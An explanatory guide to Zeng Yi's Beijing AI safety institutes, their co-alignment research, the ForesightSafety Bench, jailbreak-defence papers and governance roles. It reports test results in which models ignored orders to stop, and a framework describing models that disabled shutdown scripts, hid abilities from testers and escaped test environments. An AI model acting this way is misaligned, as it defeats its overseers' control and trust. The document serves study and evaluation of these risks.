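# Working with Zeng Yi's Beijing institutes on AI ethics, safety and governance

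## What are Zeng Yi's institutes, and how do they fit together?

Zeng Yi is a Chinese computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence modelled on the brain, and on the ethics, safety and governance of AI. He has founded or led several linked bodies in Beijing. Two, the BrainCog Lab and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, are part of the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state research institute. The others are the Center for Long-term AI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment (the Key Laboratory). Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI systems that are much more capable than people in line with human intentions and values. Another AI safety researcher, long associated with Virginia Tech in the United States, also publishes as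 Yi Zeng, so readers can check the affiliation on a paper to see whether it comes from the Beijing group.

Zeng joined CASIA in 2012 and rose from assistant researcher to full researcher, according to his entry (*曾毅*) in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. He argues that the brain coordinates perception, reasoning, language and movement better than any other system, and keeps doing so for decades. In his view, a promising way to reach human-level AI is therefore to work out how the brain processes information and build computational models on that basis. An earlier Tsinghua University biography lists him as deputy director of CASIA's centre for brain-inspired intelligence and director of an AI ethics centre at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that the city helped set up in 2018.

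The Beijing Academy was also the lead issuer of the Beijing AI Principles, which a team under Zeng published on 25 May 2019, according to the encyclopedia article *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*. Peking University, Tsinghua University, CASIA and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent co-issued them. The fifteen short principles are all voluntary. Under them, developers should serve human interests and control risks, and those who deploy AI should obtain informed consent from the people it affects. The governance principles call for caution with applications that could displace many workers. The last principle calls for continuing research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, roughly the agenda of the institutes Zeng founded later.

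### The CASIA groups and the Center for Long-term AI

BrainCog is short for Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence. Zeng's page on the BrainCog Lab site, *Yi Zeng*, lists him as the lab's director and as a professor in two schools of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS), through which the Academy's institutes train their graduate students. The lab is therefore an ordinary academic research group in most respects. It belongs to a state institute and has ties to a university.

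The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance is the policy and philosophy counterpart. Zeng is its founding director, though his biographies give no founding date. Its team page lists seven research fellows, all with posts at CASIA, and seven student fellows, six of whom are graduate students at UCAS. It lists the centre's foreign partners as "collaborating fellows", from universities in Munich, Cambridge, Eindhoven and Pretoria. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-directs a China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance. According to GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, that centre is also at CASIA.

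Much less is publicly known about the Center for Long-term AI. *Yi Zeng*, a profile by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, names him as the centre's founding director, but its founding date, legal form and source of money are not public. Its intellectual purpose is clearer from Zeng's slide deck *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, which carries the centre's web address and moves from limits that AI must not cross to a society in which people and AI systems live together. Zeng argues that human values will also have to adapt, and that this will be harder than aligning AI with people because human minds change slowly. The deck cites a 2023 paper on the same theme that Zeng wrote with Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang, both research fellows at the ethics centre.

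### Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory

Beijing-AISI is the youngest and most visible of the separate institutes. Elmgren and Guest write in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Zeng has led it since mid-2024. They also interpret the abbreviation as a bid for status, because "AISI" was already the usual short form for the government-backed AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The institute's Chinese name, 北京前瞻人工智能安全与治理研究院, adds the word *qianzhan* ("foresight"), which a search for Chinese documents should include.

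The fullest public profile of Beijing-AISI comes from one of its partners, Liu Chao Lab, a psychology group at Beijing Normal University. The lab says that the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, and that the institute's task is to connect safety research with self-regulation by companies and with government oversight. It says the institute also studies long-term AI risk. The academic partners are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three Beijing universities (Peking, Tsinghua and Beijing Normal) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. The company partners include RealAI, Trusfort and Ascend Innovation; these names come from an older version of the lab's profile, which gives them more clearly in English. In its own short statement, Beijing-AISI puts more emphasis on technical products, such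 as evaluation systems and foundation models built for safety.

The same profile calls Beijing-AISI a "new-type research and development institution", a category that China's Ministry of Science and Technology defined in guidelines in 2019. Such an institution is an independent legal entity that does research and provides research services. It has more than one kind of investor and more freedom in hiring and management than a government unit. It may register as a public institution, a private non-profit or a company. CASIA, by contrast, belongs to the Academy, relies heavily on state funds, and fills many of its permanent posts from a quota that the state sets. Unlike a university, a new-type institution ordinarily cannot enrol students or award degrees in its own name.

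In principle, then, Beijing-AISI can recruit faster than CASIA and on more varied terms, but it offers less job security than a state post. How far this holds in practice depends on which of the three legal forms it took, which is not clear from its public profiles. Its headcount, its budget and the terms of its company partnerships are not public. The municipal bureau supervises it but may not be its main funder, because in China the two roles can belong to different bodies.

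The Key Laboratory has a more conventional structure. CASIA leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as co-founders, and Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists Zeng as director. The deputy director is Liu Chao, whose group, Liu Chao Lab, announced the news in *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. The city first presented the laboratory publicly on 29 March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference in Beijing, as part of a "collaborative innovation matrix" involving seven municipal key laboratories.

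Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile* puts the key laboratory's staff at more than 50 researchers, in fields from AI and brain science to ethics and psychology. This is the only staff figure for any of the five bodies. The key laboratory aims to combine two kinds of alignment, one through outside supervision of an AI system and the other through mechanisms inside it. Beijing has many municipal key laboratories, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) counted 23 in AI alone.

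### One paper, five affiliations

These organisations are formally separate and have different purposes, but the author list of one paper suggests that they overlap. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, presents a large set of safety tests for AI models. Its 21 authors list five affiliations: Beijing-AISI, the Key Laboratory, the BrainCog Lab, UCAS and "Long-term AI" (the name papers use for the Center for Long-term AI). The affiliations are combined as follows.

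| Affiliations on the paper | Authors |
|---|---|
| Beijing-AISI, Key Laboratory, BrainCog Lab | 6 |
| The same three, plus UCAS | 7 |
| The same three, plus Long-term AI | 3 |
| All five | 1 (Zeng) |
| Beijing-AISI, Key Laboratory, Long-term AI | 2 |
| Key Laboratory, BrainCog Lab, Long-term AI | 1 |
| Beijing-AISI only | 1 |

Of the 21 people, 17 list Beijing-AISI, the Key Laboratory and the BrainCog Lab, and only one lists a single body. The other two affiliations, UCAS and Long-term AI, divide the team almost completely, and only Zeng lists both. This is probably because the graduate students list UCAS and established staff list Long-term AI. The ethics centre's team page also names Lu Enmeng, Fan Jinyu and Ruan Zizhe, who all list Long-term AI, as research engineers. Nobody lists the ethics centre as an affiliation.

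The same people are also listed under different affiliations in different documents. Zhao Feifei, joint first author of the benchmark, has a Beijing-AISI email address on the paper but is listed as an associate researcher at CASIA in the expert list of *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), a statement by AIR Net, an international research network that Zeng co-chairs. Zhao Dongcheng is listed as an assistant professor at CASIA on the ethics centre's page and as a senior researcher at Beijing-AISI in the AIR Net list.

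For a newcomer, these institutes are largely one team spread across several legal entities, and there are fewer entities than names. The BrainCog Lab and the ethics centre are units of CASIA. A municipal key laboratory normally belongs to its host institution, here CASIA or one of the two partner universities, and does not employ people itself. That leaves CASIA and Beijing-AISI as the main possible employers, plus the Center for Long-term AI if it employs anyone. The choice of employer will determine a newcomer's pay, job security and perhaps route to a degree, but it will probably make much less difference to who their colleagues are.

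An author list is limited evidence. Researchers often list a body that gives them a title or a grant but no salary, and none of the 21 authors lists Peking University or Beijing Normal University, although both co-founded the Key Laboratory. The single team is the core group around Zeng. Liu Chao's psychologists and any Peking University researchers in the laboratory have their own home departments, and someone who joined the laboratory through one of those departments could have quite different colleagues.

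### The Renmin University listing

Since mid-2026 another institution has appeared beside Zeng's name. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) lists Zeng's affiliations as Beijing-AISI and the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China, but not CASIA. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh jointly lead its AI safety programme.

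Renmin is a large Beijing university traditionally strong in the humanities and social sciences. The Gaoling School, founded in April 2019, is its AI faculty. The school's finances are better documented than those of Zeng's institutes. Renmin University's education foundation (中国人民大学教育基金会) reports in *高瓴高礼教育发展基金项目执行报告* (2026) that the alumnus Zhang Lei pledged 300 million yuan, of which 160 million had arrived by the end of 2025. The school shares the gift with a second Renmin institute and spent 15 million yuan of it in 2025.

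The change can be dated to between February and July 2026. When Zeng lectured at Peking University's Yenching Academy on 5 November 2025, the hosts introduced him as a CASIA researcher and dean of Beijing-AISI (Yenching Academy, *Zeng Yi*). China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview from 13 February, still lists him at CASIA, as does the benchmark paper from the same month. By 4 July he was speaking at the World Peace Forum in Beijing as Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at the Gaoling School, according to the news site Guancha (观察者网) in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Guancha also gave his post at Beijing-AISI but did not mention CASIA.

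Zeng therefore holds a Renmin chair and most likely took it up between February and July 2026. Public documents do not show whether he also left CASIA. The strongest hint that he did comes from two reports from the same programme. The earlier one, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, lists its writing group under Beijing-AISI, CASIA and the Key Laboratory. The report from a year later lists the group under Renmin and Beijing-AISI, including Lu Enmeng and Wang Zhengqi from the earlier team. If Zeng had only added a chair, he would have had little reason to drop CASIA, let alone the laboratory he directs. Still, contributor lists are short and people choose which affiliations to give, and several undated web pages, including the ethics centre's, still place him at CASIA.

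Whether Zeng has left CASIA matters most for the BrainCog Lab, the ethics centre and the Key Laboratory, which all have CASIA as their host or lead institution. If he has left, someone else may run them now or soon. Beijing-AISI is a separate institution, and Zeng remained its dean throughout. A prospective student or employee should ask Zeng's office where he holds his main appointment and who currently directs each of the three CASIA bodies.

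## What do the institutes research, and what have they found?

The institutes' most distinctive research idea is co-alignment. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and AI systems should adapt their values to each other, and that outside oversight of the AI should be combined with motives built into it. The paper argues for a research programme and contains no experiments. The team's evidence comes from other work, mainly small simulations of helpful behaviour and a large set of safety tests on existing models.

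### The argument for co-alignment

Developers commonly train language models by having people rate the models' answers, then adjusting the models to give answers more like the ones people prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Zeng and colleagues expect it to fail once AI systems are much more capable than the people rating them.

Other researchers have proposed remedies. In "scalable oversight", AI helps people to judge AI, for example by having two models debate while a person decides which one won. In "weak-to-strong generalisation", a weaker model supervises a stronger one. An early experiment recovered much of GPT-4's ability using a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model. Zeng and colleagues object that a strong model could deceive a weak supervisor without anyone noticing, and that a superintelligence might see no reason to keep learning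 from its supervisor. Their more basic objection is that all these methods impose human values from outside, so the AI never comes to hold the values itself.

That complaint is somewhat overstated. The paper describes existing methods as relying only on human feedback and set guidelines, yet its survey includes methods in which one AI gives feedback to another. It also includes "assistance games", in which an AI that is unsure what people want tries to work it out. This is already close to what Zeng and colleagues ask for.

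Their own plan keeps external oversight but would use automated checks to search for cases where a model's values depart from human ones, explain the cause and correct it. People would still make the final decision. Developers would also match several levels of safeguards to the AI's stage of development and update them as human ethics changed.

The "intrinsic" half of the plan borrows from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the care that mammals give their young and that some species later extended to mates, kin and groups. Zeng and colleagues want to build AI in a similar order. It would first acquire a sense of self, meaning that it perceives its own body, remembers its own experience and knows what its actions cause. It would then develop theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) and affective empathy (responding to others' feelings as if they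 were its own). Moral intuition and moral reasoning should grow out of these.

Zeng and colleagues put the self first because they hold that a machine without one only processes information and does not think. They conclude that training on human ratings cannot give such a machine a real understanding of good and evil. Many researchers would dispute the premise, but someone who rejects it can still think that an AI would be safer if it took other people's interests into account.

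Each half is meant to handle cases that the other does not. External rules set limits that the AI must not cross and settle dilemmas in which an empathetic system might weigh interests differently than people would. Built-in motives give the system a reason to behave well in cases that the rules don't cover. Zeng and colleagues want both in place early, while people can still control AI, and compare the process to teaching a child.

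The most unusual part of co-alignment is that it applies to people as well as AI. Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They therefore offer draft principles for both sides, such as that people should respect an AI's privacy and that AI should ensure safety and accept constraints. The principles only concern AI at or above human level, and Zeng and colleagues concede in the paper that they guarantee nothing. In his slides, Zeng presents AI as a future partner rather than a tool or an enemy, and links this to Confucian harmony, the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu.

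Letting an AI help decide which values are good is in tension with the slides' requirement for meaningful human control and the paper's goal of keeping superintelligence "fundamentally human-centric". People would lose the fixed standard they could check the AI against. Zeng and colleagues do not explain who would decide if a superintelligence and its human partners disagreed.

### An experiment on empathy

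Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a small part of the intrinsic half in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. They took their scenario from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

The simulated world is a seven-by-five grid. An agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. Some squares hold vats, and in some layouts a person is trapped in one. The agent can smash the vats next to it, which frees anyone inside but permanently destroys the vats. The task reward includes no points or penalties for vats or people. An agent that walks into a vat is stuck until the episode ends, so it can learn from experience how harmful being trapped is.

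The agent's "imagination" is a set of randomly generated goals. As it explores, it estimates how well it could do on each of them from any position. Being trapped is bad for almost any goal, because a trapped agent can pursue none of them. Two extra terms in the reward use these estimates:

- The damage penalty compares the value of an action with the value of doing nothing, for each imagined goal, and averages the losses.
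- The empathy bonus makes the same comparison from the other person's position, using the agent's own estimates, and averages the gains and losses.

The agent then learns from a combined score:

total reward = (task reward − α × damage penalty + β × empathy bonus) ÷ ((α + β) ÷ 2)

The weights α and β set how much the damage and the other person count.

The researchers tested the agents in six layouts. In one where a rescue required a detour, neither the agent with only the task reward nor the one with an added damage penalty rescued anybody, while the full version rescued the person 99.8% of the time. In the simplest layout with nobody trapped, the task-only agent left 3.8% of vats intact and the full version left 99.2%. An earlier method, Empathy DQN, rescued people mainly when the vat lay close to the agent's route. The full version did less well in a C-shaped layout with nobody to save,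 where it left only 66.6% of vats intact, against 49.9% for the task-only agent. It apparently still smashed vats to save steps in many runs.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn to rescue people without a specific reward for rescues. It is much weaker evidence that the agent understands anyone, because the designers wrote the empathy term, chose its weight and gave the agent the other person's location. They also assumed that what is good for the agent is good for the person. That assumption is safe in a grid where everyone benefits from moving freely, but it is often false elsewhere. Tong, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the environment is too simple and that their mechanism does not depend on understanding human morality.

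Earlier experiments in Zeng's slides address the lower steps of the ladder. One uses a model that reproduces the rubber-hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. Others deal with mirror self-recognition and robot pain.

### Could anyone trust built-in empathy?

Empathy in the grid is defined by an equation, but it is hard to say what would count as empathy in a large language model or how to check for it. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) raises this problem for a related method, which trains a language model to represent itself and others in similar ways. The method can produce behaviour that appears aligned, but it is based mainly on intuition and depends on researchers correctly identifying which internal patterns stand for "self" and "other". The paper is still sympathetic to the general idea and tries to give it a firmer theoretical basis.

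Behaviour alone cannot settle the matter either, because a system that understood people well but did not care about them could act kindly whenever it expected someone to be watching. Zeng and colleagues accept this point. They note that theory of mind would help an AI deceive people as well as understand them, and cite evidence that language models can already induce false beliefs in others.

Their best reply is that empathy should never be the only safeguard. Fixed principles and real-time human oversight would limit the harm if empathy failed, and researchers would use explainable methods to look for misalignment hidden by good behaviour. This is reasonable for today's systems but less convincing for superintelligence, because the case for built-in motives began with the claim that human oversight would eventually fail. The motives would then have to hold on their own. The plan therefore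 depends on whether motives instilled in a weak system survive as it grows more capable, which can't be tested in a grid world.

### ForesightSafety Bench: design and main scores

External oversight needs measurements, and here the team has far more data, from the ForesightSafety Bench of Tong and colleagues. The municipal bureau that supervises Beijing-AISI supported the work. The benchmark has three tiers, which contain 20 pillars and 94 narrower dimensions:

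| Tier | Pillars | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | 6 on harmful content and privacy, 1 on the autonomy of AI agents | 35 |
| Extended | 5: robots, AI in science, social behaviour, the environment, catastrophic risks | 35 |
| Industrial | 8 sectors, including healthcare, finance and law | 24 |

The researchers adapted some tests from existing benchmarks. To fill gaps, they wrote sample cases, had a model produce variations and checked the results by hand. They tested 22 models, though not every model on every pillar, and in most cases GPT-4o judged the answers. They ran the tests for harmful content, science, the environment and industry both with plain requests and with five publicly known jailbreak templates. The scores below are percentages of unsafe responses, so lower is better.

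Basic content safety was strong. With plain requests, 17 of the 18 models in the content results scored 4.33% or less, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero. The models differed much more under jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only to 0.07%, while Llama 4 Maverick went from 1.33% to 30.47% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 4.33% to 33.07%. A few models did better under attack, including Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 3.33% to 1.73%. These models probably recognise the well-known jailbreak templates and refuse at once. If so, a low score shows resistance to familiar attacks but is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

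The results on agents were much worse. The team wrote its own test of whether a model obeys a human order to stop partway through a long task it has a strong incentive to finish. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro failed 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2%. By contrast, every model scored below 2% on a test for cheating on impossible programming tasks.

Another autonomy score, meant to measure risk when human supervision is weak, deserves little weight because the pattern of results looks more like a scoring problem than a fact about oversight. The team used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and apparently counted wrong answers as violations. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would give 75%, and 14 of the 21 models with a score landed between 74% and 79%. GPT-4o scored 98%, far worse than guessing.

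The catastrophic-risk pillar tests models with written scenarios on topics such as self-replication, mass harm and power-seeking. Average scores, where higher is less safe, ranged from 11.95% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 67.52% for Doubao Seed 1.8. On loss of control and power-seeking, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe answers 96.67% of the time, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 gave none. Nine of the 22 models scored below 14% here, although Tong and colleagues describe high scores as typical of most models. But 18 models scored above 68% on "loss of human agency", which covers encouraging people to hand over their judgement to AI.

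*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a separate benchmark that tests agents over several turns, supports the concern about control. Attacks involving loss of control succeeded more often than those involving cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear risks, perhaps because developers have focused more on the latter in safety training. A loss-of-control attack may involve only a small edit to an approval rule or a monitoring threshold, which a test of single prompts can easily miss.

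### The DeepSeek comparison

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimised for long reasoning, was less safe than its base model on most pillars, sometimes by a wide margin.

| Unsafe responses (%) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.33 | 11.67 |
| Harmful content, with jailbreaks | 9.60 | 45.33 |
| Industrial uses | 0.83 | 19.17 |
| Industrial uses, with jailbreaks | 13.42 | 38.96 |
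| Science, with jailbreaks | 21.80 | 55.33 |
| Ignoring an order to stop | 33.00 | 100.00 |
| Robots | 58.68 | 65.50 |
| Social behaviour | 58.96 | 60.65 |
| Catastrophic risks | 56.32 | 36.71 |

Tong and colleagues call this "inverse degradation" and suggest that, in a model of fixed size, training for reasoning uses capacity needed for safety. Comparing one pair of models cannot establish this, because DeepSeek may have given Speciale less safety training. The last row also shows the opposite pattern, with Speciale's score falling from 83.33% to 10.00% for self-replication and from 50.00% to 6.67% for loss of control. The data do support a practical warning that a specialised version of a model needs its own safety tests.

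### What the benchmark cannot show

A buyer or regulator can't use the benchmark to identify the safest model overall, because the rankings change with the type of risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best average on catastrophic risks but the worst score on robots (69.41%, where lower is better). GPT-5.2 had the best score on robots (9.02%) and never gave an unsafe answer about loss of control, but it ignored every order to stop.

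Most of the tests also examine what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do with real tools and consequences. The gap is widest for robots. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that a good evaluation must follow an error through the whole system, from a wrong prediction to a changed plan, a motor command and physical harm. The evaluation should also measure how quickly people notice the problem and whether the system recovers.

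Some of the scores are also uncertain. The team's own social-behaviour set has 140 cases across seven dimensions, so one answer can move a dimension's score by five points. GPT-4o was both the main judge and one of the models tested. In science, every model scored about 23% to 29% on plain requests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 24.77% to 1.64% under jailbreaks. Tong and colleagues infer that ordinary scientific questions can draw out dangerous knowledge, but the judge may also have marked some harmless answers as unsafe.

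The models tested date from early 2026 or before. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites safety documents for two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, so the scores are for an earlier generation. Zeng's later report for the World Internet Conference covers risk and governance.

### Two papers from a junior researcher

Two smaller papers give a better idea of what a newcomer might work on. Shen Guobin is first author of both and was probably a graduate student at the time, since one lists UCAS as an affiliation for Shen. Both papers appeared at major AI conferences in 2025 and use the same basic technique, which is to find a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to some property of the prompt.

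In *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), that property is harmfulness. The researchers fed models harmless and harmful prompts, recorded the internal activity at the last word-piece of each prompt, and used a standard statistical method to find the direction along which the activity varied most. They call this the safety direction. For each new prompt, the defence pushes the model's activity along that direction, which makes a refusal more likely. Changing only the 5% of values that matter most worked about as well as changing all of them and did less damage to ordinary answers. The method needs no retraining and adds almost no delay.

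The team tested nine models against ten attacks and compared the method with six other defences. On Llama 3 70B, the share of harmful requests that the model blocked rose from 61.4% to 100%, with no loss of quality on harmless tasks. Gains on the other models were smaller. On Llama 3.1 8B the share rose from 63.1% to 78.0%, while a rival defence reached 86.6% but made the model much less useful. The published results for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 1.5 7B match in 15 of 16 cells, which suggests a copying error. Shen and colleagues admit that someone with access to the model's internals could reverse the adjustment and make the model less safe. The group also publishes research on attacks, to expose flaws in current safeguards.

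Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked in *StressPrompt* whether language models respond to stress as people do. They wrote 100 prompts based on four psychological theories of stress, and 20 people rated each prompt from 1 to 10. They then gave seven models standard tests, with these prompts as background instructions. They report that the models, like people, do best under moderate stress.

The figures support a narrower conclusion, that the tone of an instruction can greatly change the performance of some models. Llama 3 8B scored 27.50 on a general knowledge test at stress level 1, 56.02 at level 5 and 53.02 at level 10, so low-stress prompts hurt its performance much more than high-stress ones. Phi-3 mini stayed at about 70 throughout. The prompts also differ in more than stress, since a relaxed instruction may tell a model to make less effort. Models also became worse at detecting bias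 as the stress level rose, which bears directly on safety.

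## What part do they play in AI governance in China and abroad?

Zeng and his institutes advise governments but have no regulatory power. Abroad, he is one of a few Chinese scientists who regularly warn international bodies that advanced AI could cause human extinction. At home, he sits on a national advisory committee. He also belongs to the group of experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Chinese leaders now use much of this group's language about losing control of AI, but it is hard to show that they got it from these experts.

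### Advisory posts

Zeng's biographies list many international posts, often in the present tense and without dates, which can make his current role look larger than it is. His most prominent post was on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts to which the Secretary-General appointed him in October 2023 and which finished its work with a final report in September 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, therefore puts his membership in the past tense, but UNIDIR still lists it as current.

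| Body | Zeng's role | What is known about its status |
|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Member | October 2023 to September 2024; ended |
| UNESCO expert group on AI ethics | Expert | The group's main task, drafting an ethics recommendation, ended when UNESCO adopted the text in 2021 |
| World Health Organization expert group on AI for health | Expert | Listed in September 2024; no end date public |
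| UNIDIR | Non-resident senior fellow | Undated |
| Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) | Commissioner | Undated |
| *International AI Safety Report 2025* | Member of the expert advisory panel | The report came out in January 2025 |

The UNIDIR and GC REAIM posts both concern military AI. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague that publishes the commissioners' profiles, also names Zeng as founding director of a Defense AI and Arms Control Network.

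The UN advisory body's seven recommendations were an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and capacity building, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The General Assembly took up the first two in August 2025. The new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the same month. Zeng's biographies list no seat on the panel, but most of them probably predate it. The UN's membership list would show whether he is a member.

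### The Security Council and Capitol Hill

Zeng briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023, at a meeting on AI and international peace. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects only encouraging statements, quotes the main passage. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Zeng told the council that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction existed in both the short and the long term. He added that nobody had yet given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades. His later proposal for co-alignment is an attempt to supply them.

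China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also addressed the council. He warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to keep the ability to press a stop button at critical moments. Both speakers feared a loss of control, but Zhang was more confident that governments could prevent it.

In April 2026 Zeng took the same message to Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill. The speakers were Zeng, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) dates the event to 30 April, while MIRI dates the video to 29 April, perhaps because of the time difference.

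Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical method for doing so. Xue, who answered the questions about policy, said international efforts are fragmented because the risks are uncertain, the technology moves faster than the rules, and geopolitics keeps the major AI countries apart. Xue described Chinese regulation as quick, open to revision, and more inclined to nudge companies than to punish them heavily.

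Zeng also gives these warnings to Chinese audiences. The news site Guancha headlined its July 2026 report from the World Peace Forum with his statement that the extinction risk "has always existed". In 2023, he signed two international statements, one calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the other comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

### CnAISDA and Zeng's place in it

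CnAISDA, a coalition of existing institutions, made its public debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies linked to China's industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

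When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. They concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad and its second was to advise the government. Because it was a coalition, the government also didn't have to choose just one of the institutes that wanted the role.

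Britain's institute, by contrast, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Both it and the American institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025) are government bodies that test advanced models themselves. Several CnAISDA members also test models, but separately. In one respect CnAISDA is closer to the original British and American institutes than the French and Indian ones are. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", whereas France and India did not discuss loss of control when they announced their institutes.

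CnAISDA's relationship with the state is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who publicly champions it, says that it has government support. Singer and colleagues suggested that the support might come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Consistent with this, the head of one of the commission's centres later spoke at a plenary session that CnAISDA hosted at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to an article introducing CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025).

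The framework, which CAICT and other members launched at the session, is the network's clearest domestic product so far. It builds on safety commitments from December 2024, signed by seventeen Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The framework adds international cooperation and the prevention of risks from the most advanced models. It remains voluntary, and CAICT plans to support it through disclosure and testing.

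Zeng had been working towards such a network since at least June 2024, when he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". That September, he showed a slide at the UN with a name almost identical to CnAISDA's Chinese one. In a speech the same month, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), he argued that China needed safety laboratories, evaluation centres and a network to connect government, industry and universities. MIRI names him among CnAISDA's leaders, along with Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

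However, the network that emerged centres on Tsinghua, and Zeng is one of several senior figures in it. Singer and colleagues describe Beijing-AISI as something like an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing, and say that it appears to test Chinese models, which the ForesightSafety Bench results confirm. Despite its name, it is not the national institute.

### The national committee and the safety framework

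Zeng's main formal role in national policy is his seat on the committee for the governance of "new generation" AI, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. A Chinese report from March 2025 still listed him as a member. Xue has chaired the committee. In 2021 it published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. Such norms guide researchers and companies, but binding rules come from regulators, mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China. How often the committee meets and what Zeng has contributed to its texts are not public.

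The AI Safety Governance Framework is closer to regulation, since it steers standards and company practice. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, compiled *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years, in September. The Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and specialist bodies, research institutes and companies helped. Beijing-AISI's participation is unconfirmed, though it would be a natural contributor. An applicant can look for its name in the acknowledgements at the end of the framework.

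Whoever wrote it, the framework covers many of the dangers that concern Zeng's team. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments into real systems. In the preface, TC260 asks whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control. The framework also makes innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, so safety has to compete with it.

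### The World Internet Conference reports

Most of the group's governance research consists of reviews and proposals. The largest recent example is the World Internet Conference's report of November 2026, produced by the programme that Zeng leads with Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The eleven members of the writing group were Zeng, four of his colleagues, two people from the conference and four from UCAS. Dozens of outside contributors supplied text or comments, including Xue, staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, and members of European safety organisations such as SaferAI.

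The writing group sorts risks into five areas:

- **Misuse and crime**, such as fraud and cyberattacks
- **Information integrity**, such as deepfakes and false news
- **Critical systems**, such as failures in finance, healthcare or power supply
- **Social cognition and structure**, meaning slow effects on jobs, education and independent judgement
- **Catastrophic and existential risks**, such as loss of control and self-replication

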